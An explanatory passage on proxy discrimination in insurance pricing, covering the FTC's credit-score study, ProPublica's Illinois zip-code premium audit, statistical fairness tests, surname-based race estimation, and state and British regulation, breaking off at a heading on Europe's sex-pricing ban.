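To build a credit-based insurance score, developers take past policies whose claims they know and look up each customer's credit record from the start of the policy period. They then fit a model that uses the credit data to predict, usually, the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. Premiums already reflect age, driving record and other accepted factors, so customers with a high loss ratio cost more than those factors predict. Other models predict the number of claims or their total cost.

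Typical inputs to a credit-based insurance score are late payments, debts in collection, bankruptcies, balances close to the credit limit, recent applications for credit and the age of accounts. Insurers keep most formulas secret, but the FTC built its own model with 15 variables, each of which contributes a multiplier. The first multiplier is 1.14 for a driver with no serious delinquencies or adverse court records and 1.00 for a driver with any. The second is 1.25 for a driver with no account above 75% of its limit and 1.00 for a driver with six or more such accounts. A driver with the higher multiplier on both variables has a score 1.14 × 1.25 = 1.425 times that of an otherwise identical driver with 1.00 on both. The score is the inverse of predicted cost, so a higher score means lower risk, and the second driver's predicted cost is about 43% higher.

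Some insurers use the score in underwriting, when they decide whether to offer a policy and assign the customer to a risk pool with a base premium. Others use it in rating, when they adjust that premium for the individual. Fair Isaac, a credit-scoring company, introduced a score for car insurance in 1995, and by 2007 the 15 largest car insurers all used such scores. Competition helped the scores spread, because an insurer that predicts claims better than its rivals can offer lower prices to customers the rivals overcharge, leaving the rivals with customers they undercharge.

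### Prediction without a known cause

An insurer can profit from a stable correlation without understanding it. In the FTC's data, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores made 11.8 collision claims a year per 100 insured cars, compared with 5.4 in the highest tenth. Even so, most drivers with low scores made no claim in a given year. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) objects that drivers with clean driving records can pay more just because of their credit.

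Researchers and industry critics have proposed several explanations for the link between low credit scores and more insurance claims. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully. Financial trouble may distract drivers, or lead them to claim for small damage that a richer person would pay for themselves. Households with low scores may share cars and so put more miles on each one.

The FTC could test only one explanation, that people with low scores maintain their cars less well. If this were the main cause, the score should matter much less for new cars. Among the newest cars, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers 1.68 times as much in property damage claims as drivers in the highest tenth. Among the oldest cars, the ratio was 1.81, so maintenance can explain only a small part of the relationship between scores and claims. These claims are for damage to other people's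 property, so the score is also unlikely to reflect mainly how readily drivers claim for small damage to their own cars.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007) argues that if insurers need not show a meaningful connection to risk, they could price by any characteristic, such as hair color. If the correlation between credit scores and risk is unexplained, the score may work by standing in for race.

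### How to test for a proxy

To test whether a variable stands in for a protected attribute, an analyst fits the model without the attribute, fits it again with the attribute, and checks how much the variable's weight changes. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers in each of two groups, with these average claims per year.

| Credit | Group A: drivers | Group A: average claims | Group B: drivers | Group B: average claims |
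|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 750 | $500 | 250 | $600 |
| Poor | 250 | $600 | 750 | $700 |

Within each group, drivers with poor credit cost the insurer $100 more than drivers with good credit. Group B drivers also cost $100 more than group A drivers with the same credit, perhaps because more of them live in areas with heavy traffic, which the insurer does not record.

A model that leaves out the group sees only that drivers with good credit cost $525 on average and drivers with poor credit cost $675. It gives poor credit a weight of $150. Once the model includes the group, the weight falls to $100. The difference follows from a simple equation:

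weight without the group = weight with the group + (extra cost of group B at equal credit) × (group B's share of poor-credit drivers − its share of good-credit drivers)

In the example, 150 = 100 + 100 × (0.75 − 0.25). Economists call the extra $50 omitted-variable bias. It disappears if the groups cost the same at equal credit or have equally good credit.

The shift in weight also shows that one-third of the increase in group B's average premium comes from the proxy. If the insurer ignored credit, it would charge everyone $600. With the $150 weight, group B pays $637.50 on average. With the $100 weight and the same price for both groups at equal credit ($550 or $650), group B pays $625 on average. The other two-thirds of the increase remains because poor credit predicts higher claims within each group and is more common in group B.

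This is a coefficient-shift test ("coefficient" is the statistical term for a weight). *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) takes the approach from a 2011 paper by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, but shows that the usual standard errors fail when the data are an insurer's quoted prices. The FTC made the same comparison in 2007, using claims.

### What the FTC found

Five insurers, which together held 27% of the market, supplied records of 1.4 million policies from July 2000 to June 2001. Insurers do not record customers' race, so the FTC used Social Security records, a list of Hispanic surnames and neighborhood census data to estimate it. The FTC did this for 400,000 policies, including every policy with a claim, and weighted them to match the country's car owners by race and neighborhood income.

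Insurers had probably set most of the premiums in the data without scores. The FTC therefore compared predicted claim costs from two models, one with standard factors such as age and driving record and one that added the score. Adding the score lowered predicted costs for 59% of customers and raised them for 41%. The last column of the table uses the score's weights from a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income.

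| Group | Median score, as a percentile of all drivers | Share whose predicted cost rose | Average change in predicted cost | Average change after controlling for race and income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23rd | 64% | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | 32nd | 53% | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Asian | 52nd | 34% | −4.9% | −4.8% |
| White | 54th | 38% | −1.6% | −1.4% |

Adding the score benefited Asian drivers more than White drivers, although the two groups had similar scores. Without the score, the model gave a lot of weight to being a new customer and to buying little liability coverage, both common among Asian drivers. Including it reduced those weights. A new variable can therefore change a group's prices both through its own weight and by reducing the weight of other variables.

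Adding the credit score moved predicted costs closer to actual claims for Black and Hispanic drivers. For every dollar of premiums, insurers had been paying out 80 cents in claims for Black drivers and 81 cents for Hispanic drivers, but only 67 cents for Asian drivers and 62 cents for White drivers. These premiums were not calibrated within groups, and they favored Black and Hispanic drivers most. This supports the insurers' case, although it does not explain why the claims differed. The score did not help in the same way with Asian drivers, because it cut their predicted costs by more than White drivers' even though their claims were higher relative to premiums.

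The FTC then checked whether scores predicted claims within each group. Claims generally fell as scores rose in every group. If the score were only a stand-in for race, two Black drivers with different scores would have the same expected claims. The evidence was weakest for Asian drivers, the smallest group. Among them, the difference in claims between drivers with the lowest scores and those with higher scores was statistically significant only for comprehensive coverage, which pays for theft and damage not caused by collisions.

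The score could still be partly a proxy for race, because the groups' claims differed even after the FTC accounted for the standard factors. Insurers paid 43% more in collision claims for Black drivers than for White drivers, and 33% more for Hispanic drivers. The next table compares what drivers in the lowest and highest tenths of scores cost insurers, before and after the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income.

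| Coverage | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to others' property | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Injury to others | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

For property damage coverage, the extra cost associated with a low score grew slightly, so the score was not a proxy for race there. The extra cost shrank by 8% to 10% for injury and collision coverage and by 22% for comprehensive coverage. The FTC advises caution about the comprehensive figure because it lacked a good measure of how theft varies by location, and the race variables may have captured some of that variation.

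Across all four coverages, the proxy effect accounted for 1.1 of the 10 percentage points by which the score raised Black drivers' predicted cost, or about a ninth. For Hispanic drivers, it accounted for 0.7 of 4.2 points, or a sixth. Three of the four other variables the FTC tested had proportionally similar or larger proxy effects. For example, the geographic risk measure raised Hispanic drivers' predicted cost by 3.3%, but by only 2.2% after the same controls. Credit history therefore looks less exceptional, but a premium based on many ordinary variables may contain several small proxy effects.

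The true proxy effect of the score may be somewhat larger than the estimate, because even the FTC's best data on race contained errors. Such errors leave part of the difference between racial groups in the score's estimated effect. When the FTC used only neighborhood data on race, which are less precise, it found a smaller proxy effect.

### The search for a less unequal score

Congress also asked whether insurers could predict claims about as well with less harm to minority groups. The FTC started with 180 variables from credit reports and built a baseline model by repeatedly adding the variable that most improved the prediction, until the model had 15. It then built alternatives in three ways.

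The FTC built one alternative model by controlling for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income while choosing the variables and setting their weights. Thirteen of the 15 variables stayed the same. It built another using only White drivers' data, so no variable could gain weight by distinguishing between races. Both models predicted claims about as well as the baseline, but Black and Hispanic drivers' scores hardly changed relative to everyone else's, which is consistent with the small proxy effect. Most of the gap comes from differences in credit records, since 44% of Black drivers and 15.5% of White drivers had the delinquencies or court records that the first variable counts.

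The third approach penalized variables that differed between White and minority drivers. The FTC scored each variable by how well it predicted claims, minus twice how well it predicted minority status. The resulting model used no variables directly about late payments. It put 14% of Black drivers in the lowest tenth of scores, compared with 27% under the baseline, but it predicted claims much less well. When the FTC did not double the penalty, the group differences remained much larger.

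The FTC concluded that no readily available model met both aims. But it tried only a few penalties, and a finer search might have found a better compromise. All the candidate variables came from credit reports, so the FTC could not tell from this search whether other information, such as accurate mileage, would make credit history less useful.

### Objections to the data

One of the five commissioners voted against the study. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* (Harbour, 2007) objects that the FTC relied on data that insurers chose to hand over, although it had the power to compel them to provide data. Some companies that had contributed to the industry's original database refused to share their records with the FTC. The remaining records did not identify the insurer, so the FTC could not check them for selection bias. Minority and poor drivers were underrepresented,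 and high-risk drivers probably were too. Harbour accepted that scores might predict claims but thought the proxy effect could be larger than the study found. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies compared the study to smoking research based on data selected by tobacco companies.

Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, replied that insurers hold no data on race and so could not have known which records would produce a favorable result. They pointed out that companies had given written assurances about the data and could be prosecuted if they had lied. They added that a separate industry database of claims showed the same relationship between scores and risk. The Texas insurance regulator had used its legal authority to collect data from six insurers and had likewise found that scores predicted claims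 and that Black and Hispanic drivers had lower scores.

These replies answer the charge that the correlation with claims resulted only from the insurers' selection. They are less convincing on the size of the proxy effect, because the commissioners cited no independent estimate of it. The FTC repeated part of its analysis on the riskiest fifth of its sample and found a similar relationship between scores and claims, but this did not test for a proxy effect.

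Much of the remaining dispute was about which effect on prices mattered more. In PropertyCasualty360's *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007), David Snyder of the American Insurance Association said that scores reduce the subsidy from good risks to bad ones, so most consumers pay less. The consumer groups emphasized that minority drivers would pay more. Both claims are consistent with the FTC's figures. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007), Leibowitz accepted that scores were not mainly a proxy for race but called the results "no cause for celebration".

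### Proxies that nobody intended

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as disparate impact from a practice that is useful to a company at least partly because of its unequal effect. By this definition, the FTC found a small amount of proxy discrimination in credit scoring, but most of the burden on Black and Hispanic drivers was ordinary disparate impact.

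Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model included their genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price also falls mainly on Black customers, but membership would probably predict claims just as well if the model included race, so the pricing would have a disparate impact by race without membership being a proxy for race.

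The insurer in the example may not know that its model uses group membership. Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxies are "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids a trait that predicts the outcome and the permitted data cannot capture the same information more directly. A learning algorithm searches for any correlation that improves its predictions, so if the company removes obvious substitutes such as zip code, the algorithm finds less obvious ones. In car insurance, for example, shopping at a men's clothing store could stand in for gender (Prince 2020, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*).

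More data can increase or reduce proxy discrimination, depending on whether it merely identifies the group or measures the causes of claims. A person's genes may predict disease in a way that no ordinary record captures, so a model with more data finds better stand-ins for them. But if race predicts car claims only because it is related to things like traffic, theft or mileage, measuring those directly would leave less for a proxy to capture, much as measuring cystatin C did in the kidney equation.

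Prince and Schwarcz expect little from banning obvious proxies or from traditional disparate-impact lawsuits. Their alternatives include allowing only approved variables, requiring companies to collect and disclose data on protected groups, and requiring a plausible causal link between a variable and the outcome. They also suggest models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables, as the FTC did when it controlled for race. The causal requirement would be the hardest for credit scores to meet, since nobody has established why they predict claims.

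### Restrictions on credit scoring

By June 2006, 48 states had regulated insurers' use of credit information, but most still allowed it. Twenty-seven had adopted a model law, or a very similar one, that barred insurers from refusing coverage or raising rates solely because of credit. Hawaii banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts effectively banned it through their control of rates. New Jersey had dropped an earlier ban. Maryland barred insurers from using credit history to price existing customers' policies, and Oregon barred them from using it to raise those customers' rates.

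The FTC compared the four states that did not allow scores between 1996 and 2003, including New Jersey, with most of the others. Claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to other injury claims in the states that allowed scores and fell slightly in the four that did not. Higher premiums may have led some drivers with low scores to go without insurance. But most of the change came before 2000, when scores had probably not yet affected most premiums, and four states are a small comparison group. The share of drivers who had to buy insurance through state programs of last resort changed in nearly the same way in both groups, so there is little sign that scores made insurance easier or harder to get.

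The study's predictions give a rough estimate of how bans would change each group's premiums, though it did not measure the effect of actual bans. If premiums followed predicted cost, removing the score would lower them by about 9% on average for Black drivers and 4% for Hispanic drivers, and raise them by about 5% for Asian drivers and 1.6% for White drivers. These figures describe customers in 2000 and 2001, but large differences in credit persist. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy group, cites a 2022 Urban Institute study in which 41% of people in Black communities had subprime credit scores, compared with 17% in White communities.

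A ban might have less effect than this calculation suggests, because insurers would have a reason to find other variables that predict the same claims. Consumer Reports (2021) wants to prohibit education and occupation as well as credit history, which would remove some of the most likely substitutes. It also urged federal officials to study telematics, programs that track how customers drive. These programs could measure driving risk directly instead of relying on a stand-in, but Consumer Reports wants safeguards against unfair discrimination.

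## Car premiums by neighborhood in Illinois, and testing without recorded race

Car insurers also price by address, and drivers in minority neighborhoods often pay more. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared premiums with claims in four states. In Illinois, nearly every insurer they studied charged the same careful driver more in majority-minority zip codes than in white ones with similar losses. A 2026 reanalysis of the Illinois data confirmed the difference. Both studies used the racial make-up of zip codes because insurers seldom record customers' race. Regulators who want insurers to test their prices face the same problem.

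### One driver, 34 insurers

In *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, ProPublica describes obtaining quotes for a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents or violations, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. Only her address changes between quotes, so credit history and driving record cannot explain why an insurer quotes two different prices.

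The quotes were for liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage to others. To measure risk, ProPublica divided insurers' total liability payouts in each zip code by the number of insured cars. It asked every state for these data, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided them. The Illinois figures cover 2012 to 2014. ProPublica then compared two fitted curves relating premiums to losses, one for zip codes where most residents were minorities and one for the rest.

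In Illinois, 33 of the 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in minority zip codes than in comparably risky white ones, and six charged over 30% more. The difference appeared at every level of risk in Illinois, but only in the riskiest zip codes in the other three states. In California, which regulates premiums most strictly, eight of 21 insurers had a difference of more than 10%.

ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago zip codes. Insurers paid out $172 a year per car in the one that includes East Garfield Park, where most residents are minorities, and $216 in largely white Lake View. But Geico Casualty quoted the standard driver $409 a year in the East Garfield Park zip code and $338 in Lake View.

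Since 1972, Illinois law has required each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury coverage throughout Chicago. Within the city, only eight of the 34 insurers had differences above 10%, and several had almost none. Allstate Indemnity, for example, charged 42% more in minority zip codes statewide but only 1.5% more within Chicago. Much of the statewide difference must therefore involve places outside the city.

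### Whether area losses measure an insurer's risk

The insurance industry and California's insurance department objected that average losses in a zip code do not measure any one insurer's risk. The Illinois department said that the method oversimplified the comparison. Insurers do not publish their losses by zip code, so ProPublica could not test the first objection for the 34 companies. It found one California filing in which Nationwide disclosed its own losses. Using those instead of the state's figures raised the difference for Nationwide's subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. This evidence is useful but covers only one insurer in another state.

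The objection is stronger for a single company than for the whole group. One insurer may attract unusually risky customers in minority areas. But the 34 insurers were the largest in Illinois, and they cannot all have higher losses than the market average in the same places unless smaller companies have much lower losses there.

Random error in the loss figures is also an unlikely explanation, because it would largely cancel out across the 104 majority-minority zip codes. In the data that Huang and Hooker reanalyzed, average losses in those zip codes were 11.6% higher than in white ones, but premiums were 35.5% higher.

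A systematic error could matter more. Illinois's figures include payouts under policies with different coverage limits. If drivers in minority areas more often buy minimum coverage, insurers pay less there for the same accident, and the average loss understates the cost of insuring the standard driver, who buys more coverage. The average loss could also overstate the risk of a driver with excellent credit if more drivers in these areas have poor credit, which predicts more claims. The public data do not show which error is larger.

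### Conditional demographic parity

Huang and Hooker tested each insurer for conditional demographic parity, which requires equal prices across groups among people with the same accepted risk factors. In its strict form the whole distribution of prices must be equal, but in practice auditors compare averages:

E[*P* | *X* = *x*, *A* = 1] = E[*P* | *X* = *x*, *A* = 0],

where *P* is the premium, *X* the accepted risk factors and *A* the protected attribute. In this audit, *A* is 1 for a zip code where at least half the residents are not white. For each insurer, the researchers fitted the equation

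log *P* = *m* + *βA* + *γ* log *L* + *ψC* + *r*

to quotes from 923 zip codes. *L* is the average loss, *C* is 1 in Chicago and 0 elsewhere, *m* is a constant, and *r* is the part of the log premium that the equation does not reproduce. The coefficient *β* measures the difference between majority-minority and white zip codes with equal losses. Because the equation uses logarithms, *e*<sup>*β*</sup> is the ratio of their premiums.

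The ratio ranged from 1.09 for Garrison Property & Casualty to 1.43 for Metropolitan Property & Casualty. At the average premium of $370, residents of majority-minority zip codes would pay between $34 and $158 more a year.

### Standard errors when the price is fixed

An auditor also needs to know how precise such an estimate is. The usual formula for a standard error treats *r* as random noise with the same spread everywhere. A pricing algorithm has no such noise, since the same profile always gets the same quote. Here *r* is the difference between the insurer's complicated formula and the auditor's simple one, and it can be systematically larger in some places than in others. The estimate is still uncertain, because a different sample of profiles would give a different result.

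Suppose an auditor compares average prices in 100 minority and 800 white zip codes, and prices have a standard deviation of $100 in the minority group and $40 in the white group. The usual formula pools the two groups' variances and gives the difference in averages a standard error of $5.30. The correct figure is √(100²/100 + 40²/800), or $10.10, and nearly all of it comes from the minority group, which is smaller and more varied. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the usual formula gives $10.10 and the correct figure is $5.30. The usual formula can therefore understate or overstate the uncertainty in the price difference.

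Huang and Hooker instead use a "sandwich" formula, which takes the size of *r* at each data point:

(*X*ᵀ*X*)<sup>−1</sup> [Σ *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>ᵀ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>²/(1 − *h*<sub>*i*</sub>)²] (*X*ᵀ*X*)<sup>−1</sup>.

Here *X* is the table of all the inputs, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of inputs for zip code *i*, and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how unusual those inputs are. The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors. For the Illinois insurers, the corrected standard error of *β* was between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual one. The correction did not change any conclusion about parity, because the price differences were so large. The formula also treats zip codes as independent draws, but insurers often give neighboring zip codes similar prices, so even the corrected standard errors may be too small.

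### Making the insurer show that the difference is small

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. Even a difference of a few cents will be statistically significant with enough data. The test can also miss a large difference when there is little data, which makes the insurer appear to have passed.

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as a tolerance set in advance. The insurer passes only if the data rule out a difference that large. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and compares it with the tolerated range. The table uses invented intervals and a tolerance of $20 in either direction.

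| 90% interval for the price difference | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| $4 to $12 | flagged | pass |
| −$10 to $40 | not flagged | insufficient information |
| $30 to $50 | flagged | fail |

An insurer does not pass if there is too little data to reach a conclusion, and the auditor must then collect more. This gives insurers a reason to supply enough data, whereas under an ordinary test a small sample helps them avoid a finding of discrimination.

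Huang and Hooker required insurers to meet two tolerances. The difference in premiums could be no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio of premiums had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed because of the 5% margin. On the ratio alone, 17 would have passed, nine would have failed and eight would have had insufficient information. Garrison's interval, for example, runs from about 8% to 11% higher premiums in majority-minority zip codes, which is above the 5% margin but well within the allowed range for the ratio.

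The choice of tolerance therefore matters more than the choice of statistical test. The 5% margin comes from a draft Colorado rule for life insurance, and the 0.80 ratio comes from the four-fifths rule for hiring, which compares selection rates. If applied to prices, that ratio would let an insurer charge one group 25% more than another at equal risk, which seems far too lenient for a product that most drivers must buy.

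### The proxy test

Huang and Hooker also applied the coefficient-shift test that the FTC had used on credit scores. The suspected proxy was the average loss, the only suitable variable in the public data. If its weight in predicting premiums is *φ* without the indicator for majority-minority zip codes and *φ*′ with it, the variance of the shift is

Var(*φ* − *φ*′) = Var(*φ*) + Var(*φ*′) − 2 Cov(*φ*, *φ*′).

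Both estimates come from the same quotes, so they rise and fall together, and their difference varies much less than either one. The usual formula treats them as independent and drops the last term. Including that term cut the standard error by 92% on average. For Farmers Automobile, the weight fell by 22%, a shift of 1.1 standard errors under the usual formula and 12.6 under the corrected one.

The usual formula flagged no insurers. Under the corrected formula, all 34 shifts were statistically significant, and Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose weight changed by more than 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgment.

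These flags add little to the evidence of unequal prices. The equation for omitted-variable bias gives the shift as *β* times a number that depends only on how losses and minority population are related across zip codes. That number is about 0.09 for every insurer, because all the quotes cover the same places. An insurer therefore exceeds the 10% threshold if its *β* is large or if its premiums follow area losses only weakly. The test flagged USAA Casualty, which had a difference of $35 a year, but not Metropolitan Group Property & Casualty, which had a difference of $120. The test also cannot identify which variable in an insurer's formula causes the difference, though a regulator with access to the formula could test each one.

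Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration of the method, not a definitive audit of any company. They controlled for only two factors, and approved factors they could not observe may explain part of the difference. The losses are from 2012 to 2014, but the quotes are from 2017. The quotes are also for one type of driver and may differ from what customers pay. The results are by zip code, so they do not show how much more minority customers pay on average, since many live in white zip codes and many white customers live in minority ones.

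### Inferring race from names and addresses

To compare individual customers, an auditor needs to know or estimate their race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates it from surname and address. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ<sub>*r*′</sub> P(*r*′ | *s*) P(*g* | *r*′).

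The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually from census tables. The second is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by P(*f* | *r*), the share of the group with first name *f*.

The next table works through invented figures for one customer, leaving out other groups.

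| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Residents of the area per 100,000 members of the group | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Product | 12 | 5.5 | 1 |
| BISG probability | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| People with this first name per 10,000 members of the group | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Product of all three | 60 | 110 | 10 |
| BIFSG probability | 33% | 61% | 6% |

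If the auditor assigns everyone to the most likely group, this customer counts as Black under BISG and White under BIFSG, even though one in three such customers is Black by BIFSG's estimate. The calculation also assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption often fails, for example when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

Researchers developed BISG to study health disparities, and federal regulators later used it in lending cases. In 2013 they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory car loan pricing. Critics questioned whether its estimates of race were reliable enough to justify such orders.

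### How errors in race distort an audit

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. BIFSG assigned 81% of all the voters to the right group, but only 65% of Black voters. It labeled another 32% of Black voters as White. Of the people it labeled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White.

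Random errors in the race labels make differences between groups look smaller. The average premium for each label is a mixture of the true group averages, weighted by each group's share of the people given that label. Suppose Black drivers pay $660 on average and White drivers pay $600. If 75% of the people labeled Black are Black and the rest are White, the average for people labeled Black is $645. If 10% of the people labeled White are Black and the rest are White, the average for people labeled White is $606. The auditor then finds a difference of $39 instead of $60.

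In practice, BIFSG's errors depend on where people live. It tends to label Black people in White neighborhoods as White, and White people in Black neighborhoods as Black. So the people it labels Black live in Black neighborhoods more often than Black people actually do. If insurers charge more in those neighborhoods, the audit can overstate the racial difference in premiums.

Xin and colleagues found both effects when they matched the voters to average car premiums for their zip code, age group and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters did. Random mislabeling would have reduced the estimated difference to about $1.71, but BIFSG raised it to $3.42. After the researchers controlled for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, BIFSG still overstated the difference, giving $2.27 instead of $1.74. Without these controls, BIFSG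 slightly understated the differences for Asian and Hispanic voters.

These data probably exaggerate the effect of neighborhood, because everyone of the same age and sex in a zip code has the same premium. An insurer's own records would include differences in premium between neighbors. The experiment still shows that an auditor cannot assume BIFSG gives a conservative estimate, or correct its results by multiplying them all by the same factor.

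Xin and colleagues recommend using such audits to find possible problems, not as definitive measures of discrimination. A trusted third party could instead hold customers' reported race and run the tests without revealing it to the insurer. Statisticians have also developed methods that give a range of possible differences instead of a single figure. A range would suit equivalence testing because an insurer would pass only if the whole range, including its sampling error, lay within the tolerance.

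### Unfair discrimination in rate law

Most state insurance laws prohibit rates that are "unfairly discriminatory", which differs from prohibiting disparate impact. According to ProPublica, the model legislation that states followed defines discrimination as price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Under this definition, prices are compared between customers with the same expected cost, whatever their race.

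Under this standard, an insurer may use a factor that raises Black drivers' premiums if the higher prices match higher expected claims. A disparate-impact claim starts with the unequal burden and might still succeed if another method would serve the same purpose with less harm. The FTC's credit score results could therefore satisfy rate law and still raise a question of disparate impact.

Rate law can also prohibit prices that have no racial effect. In 2014 Maryland banned price optimization, in which insurers charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around. These customers pay more than others with the same expected cost, which is unfair discrimination even if every racial group pays the same on average. The Illinois prices could violate both standards if the insurers' own losses do not justify them.

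### Rules for testing in Colorado and other states

Colorado combined the two ideas in SB 21-169, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices* (2021). The law covers external consumer data, such as credit scores, locations, occupations and purchasing habits, and algorithms that use them. Its definition of unfair discrimination includes using data that correlate with race, sex or another protected attribute and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, if the outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs". A higher average premium for Black customers therefore doesn't meet this definition if expected losses justify it.

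The law requires the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance on how insurers can show that they have tested their models. It does not require insurers to collect data on race. It also makes the information they give the regulator confidential, so outsiders usually could not repeat the tests.

Colorado has adopted rules on governance but not on testing. Its first governance rule, from September 2023, covered life insurers. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), the state extended the rule to private car insurance and health benefit plans in August 2025, and these insurers must provide evidence of compliance on request starting in July 2026. Insurers must document their principles for designing, using and monitoring external data and models.

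The only testing rule that Colorado has drafted in detail is for life insurance underwriting. The state published it in September 2023, as Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) reports. Huang and Hooker describe its steps:

- The insurer estimates applicants' race with BIFSG.
- It tests whether approval or price differs significantly by race, with or without a limited set of control variables.
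- If so, it checks whether the difference exceeds 5 percentage points in approval rates or 5% of the average premium.
- To find the cause, it applies the coefficient-shift test to its nontraditional variables.

Under the draft, an insurer passes if the first difference is not statistically significant. An insurer with few customers could therefore pass despite a large difference. Equivalence testing would prevent this. Errors in BIFSG could also change the outcome for an insurer near the 5% limit.

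Colorado was still collecting data to develop a testing rule for car insurance in April 2025, when it received the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025). In June 2026, five years after the law passed, the state reissued a bulletin confirming that it had not adopted testing standards for life, car or health insurance. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that insurers need not describe such tests in their annual reports until the state adopts standards.

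New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, gives insurers guidance rather than a fixed test. According to Huang and Hooker, the version proposed that January suggested several measures, including the impact ratio, and told insurers to identify the variables that drive any disparity. It left open whether insurers should compare all customers or only those with similar risk, and the same prices could fail the first comparison but pass the second.

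The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, had a committee on race and insurance by 2021. In December 2023 it issued a model bulletin on AI that emphasizes testing and validation to identify potential unfair discrimination. States continue to write their own rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports that the Connecticut proposal would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

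### The British "ethnicity penalty"

The charity Citizens Advice found a similar pattern in Britain. Its 2022 report, *Discriminatory pricing*, used the budgets of more than 18,000 people who had come to the charity for help with debt. People of color spent £250 a year more on car insurance than white people, and the difference remained after Citizens Advice controlled for sex, age and income.

Citizens Advice also compared prices in eight postcodes. People in areas with a large share of people of color paid at least £280 more, whatever their own ethnicity. Crime, deprivation, traffic accidents and population density did not account for the difference.

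Hann, Lynn and colleagues repeated the budget analysis in *Discriminatory Pricing* (2023), using data on more than 15,000 clients from 2022. People of color paid an average of £864 a year, compared with £616 for white people. Black clients paid 49% more than white clients.

The British evidence is weaker than the Illinois evidence on whether risk justifies the prices. The budget analysis did not control for the car, driving record, address or level of coverage, and people who seek help with debt are not typical customers. The postcode comparison covered only eight areas and did not use insurers' claims payouts. But unlike the Illinois data, the budget data record each client's ethnicity and what they spent.

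The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity and that two otherwise identical people in the same postcode pay the same. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, said that firms must be able to show that their risk factors do not result in discrimination, and that it would consider any evidence it received (quoted in The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*).

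The industry's reply addresses direct discrimination but not indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Hann and colleagues argue that insurers must now produce evidence that their pricing meets this standard or reduce the disadvantage. They also criticize the regulator for not acting on the first report, and want it, rather than a charity, to monitor prices by ethnicity.

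## Europe's ban on pricing insurance by sex

Until December 2012, insurers across Europe openly used sex to set prices. Young men paid more than young women for car insurance, women paid less than men for life insurance, and a woman who exchanged her savings for a pension got less each month than a man of the same age. A court ruling ended this for new contracts, but sex still influences prices indirectly because other inputs, such as the size of a car, partly reveal the customer's sex.

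### The exception and the court case

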